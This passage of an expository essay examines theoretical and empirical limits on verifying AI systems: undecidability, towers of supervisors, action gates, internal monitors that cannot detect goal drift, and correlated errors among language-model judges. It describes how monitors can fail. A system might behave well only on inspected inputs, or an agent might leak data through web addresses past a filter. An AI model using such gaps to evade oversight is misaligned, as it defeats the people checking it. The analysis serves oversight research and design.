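Under this rule, whether a program's next version is safe is undecidable even for programs already known to be safe. Take any program p, and let g(n) be 1 if p has stopped within n steps and 0 otherwise. This g is safe because it always answers 0 or 1. Its next version is safe only if g is constant, which means that p never stops. An algorithm that could tell, for every safe program, whether the next version is safe would therefore solve the halting problem. We can still certify the program whose first version always answers 0.

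Gumbau Mezquita wrongly claims that an algorithm certifying one changing system at every step would decide the general question in Theorem 7. Such an algorithm only has to be right about the versions this system passes through, whereas the theorem is about an algorithm that is right about every program.

The same kind of induction works for systems more capable than a program that alternates between two constant answers. Suppose the charity's payment software rewrites its planning code every night, without restriction, while a fixed outer program that the planner cannot alter blocks every payment above £5,000. Even if the planning code never reaches a final version, no version makes a larger payment.

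Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rewriting rule can avoid his theorem, but he counts the restriction as a loss of generality. The loss may be real, but its size depends on which useful changes the restriction prevents. He also says that his results do not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

### Supervisors of supervisors

A natural response is to have one AI system supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita considers a tower in which M₁ supervises M₀, M₂ supervises M₁, and so on. His Theorem 8 is that no finite tower gives an unconditional certificate that M₀ will remain safe.

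1. Each supervisor modifies itself in a way that meets the conditions of Theorem 7. Whether M₁ will go on supervising correctly is therefore undecidable.
2. M₂, which is supposed to certify M₁, is a system of the same kind, so the same difficulty applies to it.
3. Every finite tower has a top supervisor that nothing certifies, and an infinite tower has no level at which certification becomes decidable.

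Step 1 treats a question about one supervisor as a question about all programs. It also conflates two properties, since the conditions of Theorem 7 concern P, the safety property for M₀, while a supervisor's job is to judge M₀ correctly.

The assumption that supervisors modify themselves also needs a defence. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, to follow everything M₀ might do. Even if that is true, the supervisor need not modify itself. The interpreter for a programming language can run any program in that language without changing its own code.

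Every finite tower of checkers has an uncertified top, but this has nothing to do with undecidability. People who check simple sums have the same problem, because the last person's work always goes unchecked. A designer can make the problem less worrying by putting a short, fixed program at the top and having many people read it.

Gumbau Mezquita insists on powerful supervisors because he thinks systems can evade weaker ones. His argument concerns a verifier that sees only a system's answers to a fixed set of inputs. If the system's answer to an input outside that set changes from safe to unsafe, the verifier cannot detect the change. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of tests, but the verifier fails because it sees too little, and a far more intelligent one that saw the same answers would miss the change too.

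He claims that every verifier that finishes must be limited in this way, because none can examine infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can read the program instead of testing it on each input. If the whole program is "return 0", we know its answer to every input without running it.

The argument matters more for neural networks, because people can learn little from reading their billions of numerical settings. Much of the evidence about these systems often comes from their answers to test questions. Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems covers any verifier that inspects finitely many answers at each stage and accepts the system if they are all correct. Such a verifier will always accept a system that behaves well on exactly the inputs it inspects and badly on all others. As he says, whether a real system would behave like this is an empirical question.

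### Can an institution be the final judge?

Nova Spivack's *No Institution Can Be the Final Judge* extends the argument to courts, scientific bodies and AI regulators. Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, calls an institution total if it covers every claim, sound if it never endorses a false claim, and complete if it never misses a true one. His theorem is that no single institution can be all three for a nontrivial family of claims rich enough to include self-referential claims about programs. Such an institution would be an algorithm for an undecidable problem. Spivack reports that a computer has checked the proof, but this cannot show that a court or regulator fits the definitions.

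An institution can avoid the theorem by leaving some claims without a verdict. Suppose an office judges claims of the form "this program stops". It runs all the programs side by side and endorses a claim when its program stops. The office is sound, because it never endorses a false claim, and complete, because it eventually endorses every true one. It is not total, because it never reaches a verdict on a program that runs forever.

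For claims of the form "this program never stops", the office has to give up completeness too, since no algorithm can endorse all the true ones and none of the false ones. The office can endorse the claims it can prove and leave the others open. Real institutions often do this, as when a court dismisses a case for lack of evidence or a journal rejects a paper without declaring its conclusions false.

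Spivack concludes that AI governance requires several institutions with different coverage, but his theorem does not favour several over one. If ten bodies following fixed procedures were jointly total, sound and complete, a single office that consulted all ten would be too, which the theorem rules out. He also argues that if claims fall into k groups and each role concentrates on one group, covering everything takes at least k roles, but this follows almost immediately from assuming that roles specialise. A better reason to have several regulators is that they may make different mistakes, and this does not depend on the halting problem.

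The word "final" is also misleading here. A supreme court's judgments are final because no other court can overrule them, even if they are wrong.

In *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, Spivack applies the same reasoning to systems that certify their own behaviour or upgrades. He says the theorem does not constrain external verification. However, Rice's theorem applies to an algorithm wherever it runs, so a verifier outside the system is also subject to the limit. An outside verifier can still do better in particular cases if it has evidence or assumptions that the system lacks.

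### A question the system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, show how much one extra assumption can do. Their paper, later published at a 2026 symposium on responsible computing, considers an AI system A that answers questions about programs and may say "don't know". They define three properties:

- A is accurate if it is right whenever it gives an answer.
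- A group of people trusts A if they assume that it is accurate.
- A reasons at human level if it can solve every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system has all three. For their result about harmful behaviour, suppose A always finishes and does no harm while it runs. Let D be a program that runs A to check whether D itself is harmless. If A outputs "harmless", D deletes the charity's accounts. If A outputs anything else, D stops.

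1. If A answered "harmless", D would do harm and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
2. D therefore never deletes the accounts, so it is harmless.
3. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that D is harmless. A itself has to say "don't know".

Panigrahy and Sharan point out that this is a worst case, and that A could still solve a vast number of other problems. They do not claim that humans reason better than AI systems in general. The human's proof in step 3 assumes that A is accurate, and if it is not, the conclusion may be false.

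The same construction applies to a person. Suppose a program deletes the accounts if an auditor called Alice ever certifies it as harmless. If Alice never makes a mistake, she never certifies it, so it is harmless. A colleague who trusts her can certify it, even if the colleague is the weaker reasoner, and so can a computer program that assumes she is accurate. This gives some support to outside checking, because one reasoner can safely settle a question that another must leave open.

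A version of the result applies even when time is limited. For any limit of T steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that asks A whether the program will run for longer than T steps. If A answers yes, the program stops at once. An accurate A must therefore either take almost T steps to answer or say "don't know". A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program does not stop within the limit, however large T is. This version of the result still depends on a program built around A.

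### Does complexity put a limit on certification?

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) derives a limit on safety verification from a measure of information. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

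Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the relevant policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy". He proves that for any sound formal theory T and every sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

Suppose T proved such a statement for some very large n. A program could list T's proofs until it found one of these statements, and then print the x in it. This program consists of a fixed text plus the number n, which takes only about log n bits to write. The program is therefore much shorter than n bits, so K(x) is less than n and T has proved something false.

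From this, Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above any given level of complexity. But T may still be able to prove that x complies even though it cannot prove that x is complex, and a verifier only has to prove compliance.

Suppose a string x complies with a policy exactly when its last digit is 0. Half of all binary strings of any given length comply, which meets Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and most of these are nearly as complex as their length allows. Yet anyone can certify a compliant string by looking at its last digit. Anyone can likewise certify compliance with any policy that is a mechanical check on a single case, because even Q proves each true result of such a check.

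Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. This is sensible but does not fit his conclusion, because if T could not prove that a case complies, there would be no proof in T to attach.

### Machines built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no algorithm can judge every possible AI system. It argues that developers should instead build systems from parts whose properties they have already proved. The paper assumes that somebody has written a judge, a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input.

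An ordinary feed-forward neural network stops after a fixed number of operations. If its input is L bits long, a verifier can run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and apply the judge to each output. The question is therefore decidable, but this method is infeasible for inputs of realistic size. A 300-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues suggest an easier method: running the judge every time the network produces an output. If the judge rejects the output, the system replaces it with a default that the judge accepts, such as "refer this payment to a person". The combined system's final output therefore always passes the judge. This system needs more computing time, and it may be less accurate because the default is often not the best answer. They say the main difficulty in practice is writing the judge.

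An agent that runs in a loop can lose this guarantee. The language model may stop after a fixed number of words, but the agent can call it without limit. The judge also checks only one output at a time, so a judge that allows payments up to £5,000 would approve three payments of £4,000 to the same firm. Melo and colleagues propose a global step counter, or some other mechanism that forces the whole agent into a final state. They emphasise that guaranteeing that a system halts makes its alignment decidable but does not make it aligned.

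The claim about decidability also requires that the possible inputs be limited. The function g from the counterexample above always halts, and it answers 1 at n if a program p has stopped within n steps and 0 otherwise. It therefore answers 0 to every input exactly when p never stops. So no algorithm can decide, for every program that always halts, whether it always answers 0.

Gumbau Mezquita replies to them with Trakhtenbrot's theorem. He says that one fixed finite machine is decidable, but a self-modifying system might end up in any finite configuration, and no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. This is a problem only if the system can grow without limit. A system with fixed memory and a step counter has a finite number of configurations, although there may be far too many to search.

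The reply is also weak against the less demanding method. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that handles every sentence about finite structures, but many particular facts about structures of every size have short proofs. Here, one argument shows that, for halting networks of any size, the system returns either an output the judge approved or a default the judge also approves.

### Checking requests instead of programs

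*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) avoids Rice's theorem by changing what the verifier examines. In McCann's design, an agent's code can act on the world only by submitting requests in a fixed format, such as "pay £3,000 to supplier 12", to a gate that carries them out or refuses. The gate checks whether the program has permission to make a payment by looking at a table, which it can do however complicated the program is. It doesn't have to determine whether the program will ever misuse money, which is a question about the program's behaviour and so falls under Rice's theorem.

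McCann gives the example of an agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web, with a filter that checks only the emails. The agent could leak private data by putting it in a web address. If every action has to go through one gate, no path remains unchecked, but the gate still needs a rule that catches the leak, and encoded data in a web address is hard to recognise. The operator could instead forbid browsing by any program that has read the database. This rule is easy to enforce, but it blocks a lot of harmless browsing.

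McCann acknowledges that the gate enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. Most existing agent frameworks also mix computation with action, so developers would have to rebuild them.

His companion paper, *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), contains computer-checked proofs about this design. One of them concerns a tower of programs, each governing the one below it. Every program submits its requests to the gate, so the same safety property holds at every level. Unlike Gumbau Mezquita's tower, this one does not need an endless series of certificates, because the gate never has to certify a program.

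The property is weak, though, because it requires a check before an action but does not require the check to approve the action. A system that carried out a payment after the gate had refused it would still have the property. McCann's design does stop refused requests, but because of how he defines the gate, not because of the theorem. The proofs also concern a model of the software. When he compared the running software with its formal specification, the 188th random input exposed a bug in the permission system that ordinary tests had missed.

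### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

By Rice's theorem, no checker of program behaviour can always finish, accept only safe programs and accept all of them. A checker can easily meet the first two conditions if it may reject some safe programs. Compilers for many programming languages work this way. They reject a program that adds a number to text, even if the program would never run that line.

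Proof-carrying code applies the same policy to more demanding properties. A program's supplier must attach a proof that the program is safe, and a small checker verifies the proof before the program runs. The checker does not have to find the proof, so it can be much simpler than the supplier.

However, the checker also rejects some harmless programs. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and empty the charity's bank account if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program will never empty the account. But nobody has proved the conjecture, so the checker rejects the program.

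Better engineering can reduce the wrongful rejection of safe programs but never eliminate it. A checker that always finishes and never accepts an unsafe program must reject infinitely many safe ones. If it rejected only finitely many, we could list them as exceptions, and the checker with its list would be right about every program, which Rice's theorem rules out.

We can't tell from this how many useful programs a checker rejects. The rejected programs may mostly be contrived, and a developer can often rewrite one to do the same thing and pass. But a checker that rejects everything also never accepts an unsafe program, so a guarantee of safety does not by itself make a checker useful.

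A conservative checker can also oversee a system that keeps changing, if the system can install a new version only after a fixed checker has verified a proof that the new version is safe and leaves the checker in place. If the original version is safe, then by induction every later one is too. The system has to wait for each check and give up improvements that it cannot prove safe. Replacing the checker with one that uses an equally strong theory runs into the Löbian obstacle.

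Gumbau Mezquita recognises these drawbacks, but argues that a verifier gives no ground for trust if it sometimes rejects a system whose observed behaviour is correct. This treats a false rejection like a false acceptance. An auditor who refuses every expense without a receipt will reject some honest claims, but the claims the auditor approves are no less reliable as a result.

Proving that a large neural network behaves safely is much harder than proving it for a short program, so a conservative checker would currently reject most large networks for any demanding property. The methods of Melo and colleagues and of McCann avoid this by placing a simpler program between the network and the world and proving something about that program. They can guarantee only what somebody can write as a mechanical check, such as payment limits and permissions. They can't guarantee that a payment is a good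 use of the charity's money.

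## Why can some errors not be seen from inside a fixed frame?

A program can pass every formal check and still act on false information. Suppose the charity's office has a thermostat that turns the heating on when its thermometer reads below 20 degrees and off when it reads above 21. The thermostat only compares numbers, so neither Gödel's theorems nor the halting problem applies to it. But its thermometer reads two degrees high, so it keeps the office too cold for the staff.

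The thermostat cannot detect from its readings that its thermometer is wrong. Two offices could differ only in their thermometers and their temperatures. In the first, the thermometer is accurate and it is 5 degrees outside. In the second, the thermometer reads two degrees high and it is 3 degrees outside. A room loses heat at a rate that depends on the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, so if the second office starts two degrees colder than the first, it stays two degrees colder, and the two thermometers show the same readings all day.

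The readings are the same in both offices, so any rule that uses only those readings to detect a faulty thermometer gives the same answer in both. If it raises an alarm in the second office, where the thermometer is faulty, it also raises a false alarm in the first. A more powerful computer wouldn't help, because it would have the same readings. Putting each thermometer in melting ice would reveal the fault, because an accurate one reads 0°C there and the faulty one reads 2°C.

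### Two runs with one record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a general version of this for AI systems that pursue a goal set by people. Their result uses four terms:

- The internal record is everything the system can read, including its inputs, states, outputs and logs.
- Drift means that the goal the system is actually pursuing in the world departs from the goal that people authorised.
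- An admissible run is one that could happen under the stated assumptions about how the system is used.
- An internal monitor is any rule that takes the record and returns a verdict.

Their Proposition 1 is that if two admissible runs leave the same record, but only one of them has drifted, no internal monitor gives the right verdict on every run. The monitor receives the same input in both runs, so it returns the same verdict for both, and that verdict is wrong for one of them.

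One of their examples is an invented citation. A bibliography entry with authors, a title, a journal and a year can look the same whether or not the cited paper exists. A checker who reads only the citing paper cannot tell, however carefully they read, but a literature search can settle it. Another is a coding agent that has to update service A through an alias. If the alias leads to service B and every response looks the same as service A's would, the agent's record does not show that it changed the wrong service.

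Adding monitors does not help if they all read the same record. Each returns the same verdict in both runs, and so does any vote among them or any supervisor who relies on their reports. This is a better argument against a tower of supervisors than Gumbau Mezquita's, because it does not require the supervisors to modify themselves. The proof also does not assume that a computer could carry out the monitor's rule, so even a monitor that could solve the halting problem would fail.

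A monitor can still guess well when one answer is right far more often than the other. Li and colleagues cite an audit of biomedical papers which found that roughly 1 in 277 contained an invented reference in early 2026. A checker who approved every paper unread would be right about more than 99 per cent of them, but would never catch an invented citation. Liu (2026) states in *LLM Capability Limits*, a student's preprint, that if two equally common situations look the same to a system but call for opposite answers, its average accuracy on the pair is at most one half, however long it computes.

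Li and colleagues also state exactly when extra information is enough. A correct rule exists if and only if all admissible runs with the same record and the same extra information have the same verdict. For the citation, the result of a reliable literature search meets this condition, but a second reading of the bibliography does not, because it adds no information.

The proposition is close to a tautology, so the main task is to show that such a pair of runs exists, which Li and colleagues acknowledge must be done for each system. No such pair exists, for example, when an auditor's record includes every invoice, because the auditor can then check the total from the record alone. Li and colleagues introduce the result through Gödel's theorems and Turing's work on adding consistency axioms, but the proof uses neither. Their argument that people must keep the authority to set a system's goals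 is separate from this result.

### How often to check from outside

If the record is not enough, somebody has to bring in outside information, and usually cannot do so after every step. Li and colleagues divide a task into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits, tests and retries. Suppose each unit is correct with probability at least p, provided that all the earlier ones were. A stretch of L units is then entirely correct with probability at least pᴸ. If the designer wants this guarantee to be at least τ, the longest permissible stretch is

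L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down to a whole number.

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the fraction is about 13.5, so the answer is 13 units. As a check, 0.95¹³ is about 0.513 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.488. The result is sensitive to both numbers. Raising p to 0.99 allows 68 units, while raising τ to 0.9 with p still at 0.95 allows only two.

With a target of 0.5, nearly half the stretches can contain an error before the outside check, so the final error rate depends heavily on how good the check is. Suppose the check repairs a faulty stretch with probability 0.99 and never spoils a correct one. The probability that a stretch is still faulty afterwards is then at most 0.487 × 0.01, or about 0.5 per cent. A task of 100 units needs eight checks, and the chance that at least one of them leaves an error is at most 3.8 per cent.

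Intermediate checks may still be useful even though a single check at the end has a lower bound, 1 per cent rather than 3.8 per cent. The 3.8 per cent includes errors that a later check repairs, and Li and colleagues warn that the two bounds cannot be used to decide which schedule is better. The comparison also assumes that one check can repair 100 units of work as reliably as 13, which is unlikely if the agent has already sent a payment that nobody can recover.

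The formula does not account for where the checker's information comes from. If drift and correct work leave the same record, a checkpoint that only rereads the record cannot tell them apart, and holding such checkpoints more often does not help. Designers also need outside information to estimate p, because they have to know how many units were correct.

### Hypotheses with probability zero

A reasoner may also have the evidence and be unable to learn from it. Bayes' rule says how to update the probability of a hypothesis H after observing evidence E:

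P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

If P(H) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 for any evidence with positive probability, so no amount of such evidence can raise P(H).

Unlike a probability of zero, a very small probability can rise with evidence. Suppose an auditor starts with odds of one to a million that the finance director is forging invoices. The auditor then finds 20 oddities, each twice as likely if the director is forging invoices as if not, and independent of the others once we know whether the director is forging invoices. The oddities multiply the odds by 2²⁰, which is 1,048,576, so the auditor now thinks forgery slightly more likely than not.

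If something happens that the reasoner gave probability zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no answer. This at least shows that something is wrong with the starting assumptions. But a forger's invoices usually have some possible innocent explanation, so the auditor will tend to blame bad luck or carelessness.

### The forecaster who expects to be right

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved a related result about forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain every evening and learns the next day whether it rained. The forecaster is coherent, meaning all the forecasts come from one probability distribution over the possible sequences of wet and dry days. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast given infinitely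 often.

Dawid showed that a coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to being well calibrated. The main steps are:

1. Give each day a score, which is 1 minus the forecast if it rains and 0 minus the forecast if it does not. With a forecast of 70 per cent, the score is 0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3. The forecaster therefore expects an average of zero.
2. Count only the days with a 70 per cent forecast. By the forecaster's own distribution, the running total behaves like the winnings in a fair game with limited stakes. The average winnings per round in such a game tend to zero with probability 1.
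3. So the forecaster is certain that the proportion of wet days among them will tend to 70 per cent.

All these probabilities are the forecaster's own, and the weather may not match them. For example, a forecaster who treats each day as the toss of a fair coin will always forecast a 50 per cent chance of rain. If it rains on 800 of the first 1,000 days, the forecast stays the same, and the forecaster remains certain that the proportion of rainy days will eventually return to a half. A colleague who knows no meteorology can see from a tally that the forecasts are poor.

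A forecaster with a more flexible distribution would learn from those 800 days, but would be just as certain of being well calibrated. For every coherent forecaster, some sequence of weather would prove this certainty wrong. For example, it might rain on every day when the forecast is below 50 per cent and on no other day. The forecaster gives this sequence probability zero in advance, because each day's weather has a probability of at most one half.

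Unlike the thermostat, the forecaster has a record that contains evidence of the fault, but the forecaster's assumptions rule out reading it as evidence of a lasting fault. A checker who reads the same record with different assumptions can therefore help, whereas a second thermostat program reading the same thermometer would not.

### Measuring a system from inside it

In *The impossibility of accurate self-measurements* (1995), the physicist Thomas Breuer considered an observer who is part of the system being measured. According to *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012), he proved that the observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole system that are the same when restricted to the observer. The observer has to record the result in their own state, which is the same in both cases.

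For example, suppose the whole system is a dial with three positions and a switch with two, giving six possible states. If the dial is the observer, it can register at most three different results, so at least two of the six states share a result. This counting argument applies to classical objects as well as quantum ones, and *Relational Quantum Measurements, Information and State Collapse* describes the theorem as valid for a large class of both.

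The argument requires that some states of the whole differ only outside the observer. If a mechanism fixed the switch's position for each position of the dial, only three combined states would be possible, and the dial's position would identify each one. The theorem also applies only to distinguishing every present state of the whole. An auditor who belongs to the charity cannot hold a complete description of it, including the auditor's own brain, but can find a duplicate invoice without one. An observer outside the charity could in principle measure all of it, though not all of a larger system that included that observer.

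### Questions about one's own answer

The physicist David Wolpert found a limit that applies even when the observer wants to answer only one yes-or-no question. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, notes that observing, predicting and remembering share a structure. Somebody sets up a device to address a question, and the device later answers yes or no. He calls anything with this structure an inference device. Such a device infers a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?"

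No device can infer everything. Suppose a device answers "yes" by lighting a lamp and "no" by leaving it dark, and the question is "Will the lamp be dark?" If the device answers "yes", the lamp is lit, and if it answers "no", the lamp is dark, so either answer is wrong.

Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, in this limited sense, to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the whole future of a classical universe. In a later review, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert stresses that such limits hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and that faster computation would not remove them. The proofs extend the liar paradox, but they do not require the devices to be able to refer to themselves.

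A similar argument limits what two devices can infer about each other. Suppose the auditor and the board each have a device, and any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other.

1. If the auditor's device can infer the board's answer, some setup makes it answer "yes" exactly when the board's device does.
2. If the board's device can infer the auditor's answer, some setup makes it answer "yes" exactly when the auditor's device answers "no".
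3. If both setups occur at once, the two answers have to be the same and also opposite, which is impossible.

So at most one of the devices can infer the other's answers, and the argument does not determine which, so it could be the auditor's. The limit applies only to questions about what the other device will answer. Both devices could infer what the charity paid for roof repairs last year, because their answers do not change that amount.

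### How these limits differ from incompleteness

All these results apply to systems far too simple for Gödel's theorems. The thermostat, the dial and the lamp each have only a handful of states, and a short program could list everything they might do. Each limit also has a different remedy.

| Limit | What causes it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent theory T does not prove Con(T) | T has enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs | Another axiom or principle |
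| Two cases leave the same record | The record omits the deciding fact | Evidence that differs between the cases |
| A reasoner never learns a hypothesis | Its starting probability is zero | Different starting assumptions |
| An observer cannot distinguish all states of a system that contains it | The whole can vary without any change in the observer | An observer outside the system |
| A device cannot infer the opposite of its own answer | The answer changes the fact in question | Another device whose answer does not |

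A stronger theory cannot replace missing evidence. ZFC proves far more than PA, but neither implies anything about the temperature of an office. We could add "this thermometer reads two degrees high" as an axiom, but we would need evidence to know it was true.

Reference information settles a case like this. It is evidence from outside the system's own record that someone can compare with the system's behaviour. A lower layer may well have it. A caretaker with an accurate thermometer can show that the office manager's thermostat is wrong, and a junior bookkeeper may know that a supplier's address is an empty shop. But a board, however much authority it has, cannot resolve what the auditor's file leaves open if it reads only that file.

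Li and colleagues mention a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The error became public after a university researcher alerted the media. The researcher did not need a higher position than Deloitte or the government to compare the quotation with the judgment.

### Shared mistakes in language models

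In many oversight plans, one language model checks another. Even if the checker can see all the relevant evidence, it may make the same mistake as the model it checks. How often this happens has to be measured, because it can't be derived from any of the theorems above.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure corrects for this:

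similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would be expected to agree. A score of 0 means two models agree no more often than this, and a higher score means their mistakes overlap more.

They then had nine models judge other models' answers to up to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because similar models may also be more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. On a multiple-choice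 version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent.

Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a larger collection of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They tested 71 models on one set of 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

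Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would tend to choose them too. But shared errors have the same practical effect whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

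Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, worked out how much evidence such votes contain. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they came from three companies, they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

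Errors in the answer key may explain part of that 0.56. When accurate judges all disagree with a wrong key, Hossain and colleagues count this as a shared mistake. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 per cent of the questions and each judge is marked wrong on 8 per cent. If the judges are right whenever the key is wrong and otherwise err independently, the apparent correlation is still about 0.48. The researchers found that adding random errors to the key barely changed the result for the smaller models, but those models make so many mistakes of their own that this is weak evidence about the strongest ones. They say their experiment does not identify the cause of the correlation.

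The correlation between a leading model's errors and a smaller open model's was only 0.07. This supports the idea that a weaker checker can catch errors a stronger one misses, but the weaker checker also makes more mistakes. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones. The group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time on one set of questions, slightly below the 93.3 per cent for three leading models from different companies. On a harder set about safety, the group scored 71.3 per cent, compared with 68.0 per cent for those three.

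Shared errors also appear in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, but that range comes from earlier research. The gap might be smaller if people had answered the same questions, because forecasters tend to be wrong together when events surprise everyone.

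### Can a model find its own mistakes?

A model that checks its own work has all the same knowledge and habits as the author, so we might expect it to be an especially poor checker. This is hard to test because a model that misses its own error may simply not know the right answer. To address this, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error in the model's own reply in one version and in the user's message in the other.

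Tsui tested how well 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length could correct errors. Their success rate was on average 64.5 per cent lower when the error appeared in their own reply than when the same error came from a user. At that rate, a model that corrected 80 of a user's errors would correct only about 28 of them in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3 per cent. This failure therefore differs from the thermostat's, because the models already had the information they needed.

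The effect was much smaller for mistakes that the models had made themselves. When Tsui presented these mistakes as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. This suggests that the models often lacked the knowledge to correct them, rather than just failing to use it.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. In a new session, each model judged whether its own earlier answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0 per cent of their wrong answers. The researchers then had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

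Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because in 79.0 per cent of cases it made the same or a compatible mistake. Jin and colleagues had more success with narrower questions about the image, which already contained the evidence needed to catch the mistake. They had the model produce a rival answer and identify a visible feature that would distinguish the two. The model then looked for that feature in a new session, without seeing either answer. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer.

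Some results that look like blindness to one's own mistakes have another explanation. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own mathematical solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so the errors in them may just have been harder to find. All three models in this comparison more easily spotted errors by the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4, than errors by the two stronger models.

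It is hard to tell whether a second model helps because it is different or because it is better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 samples (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that a Claude model had apparently written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a different company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

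Checking one's own work can sometimes help too. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a second look helped several models judge which of their answers to trust on a reasoning test, but the results were unstable on a test of common misconceptions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after training on that task, and could also check other models' solutions.

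Outside feedback is more dependable where it exists. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, concluded that self-correction works on tasks with reliable external feedback. A model that has written a program to total the charity's payments can run it on last year's ledger and compare the result with the bank's figure. The bank's figure is useful because it does not depend on the model, and a simple program can make the comparison.

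## Can a frame be revised from inside, and does a human stand outside it?

Few reasoners have a permanently fixed frame, contrary to premise 5 of the argument. The charity's auditor can propose amending the rulebook, mathematicians adopt new axioms, and some programs rewrite their own code. But whoever revises a frame has to use the current frame to choose the revision.

### Adding consistency again and again

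One simple kind of revision adds to a theory the statement that it is consistent. Repeating this from PA gives PA₁, PA₂ and so on. After all these finite stages, we can pool their axioms into one theory, PA_ω, and then add its consistency statement, Con(PA_ω), to get the theory at stage ω + 1. In his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published in 1939, Turing (1938) asked whether such a sequence eventually proves everything true. His own steps added slightly more than consistency, namely the axiom "if the previous theory proves A, then A" for every sentence A.

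He found that every true Π1 sentence has a proof at stage ω + 1, if we describe the route to that stage in a suitable way. This seems to defeat the first incompleteness theorem, but it depends on a trick. Here it is for Goldbach's conjecture, using consistency statements alone:

1. Write a program that lists PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, but tests another even number against the conjecture before each entry. Let U be the theory that pools the axioms of everything on the list.
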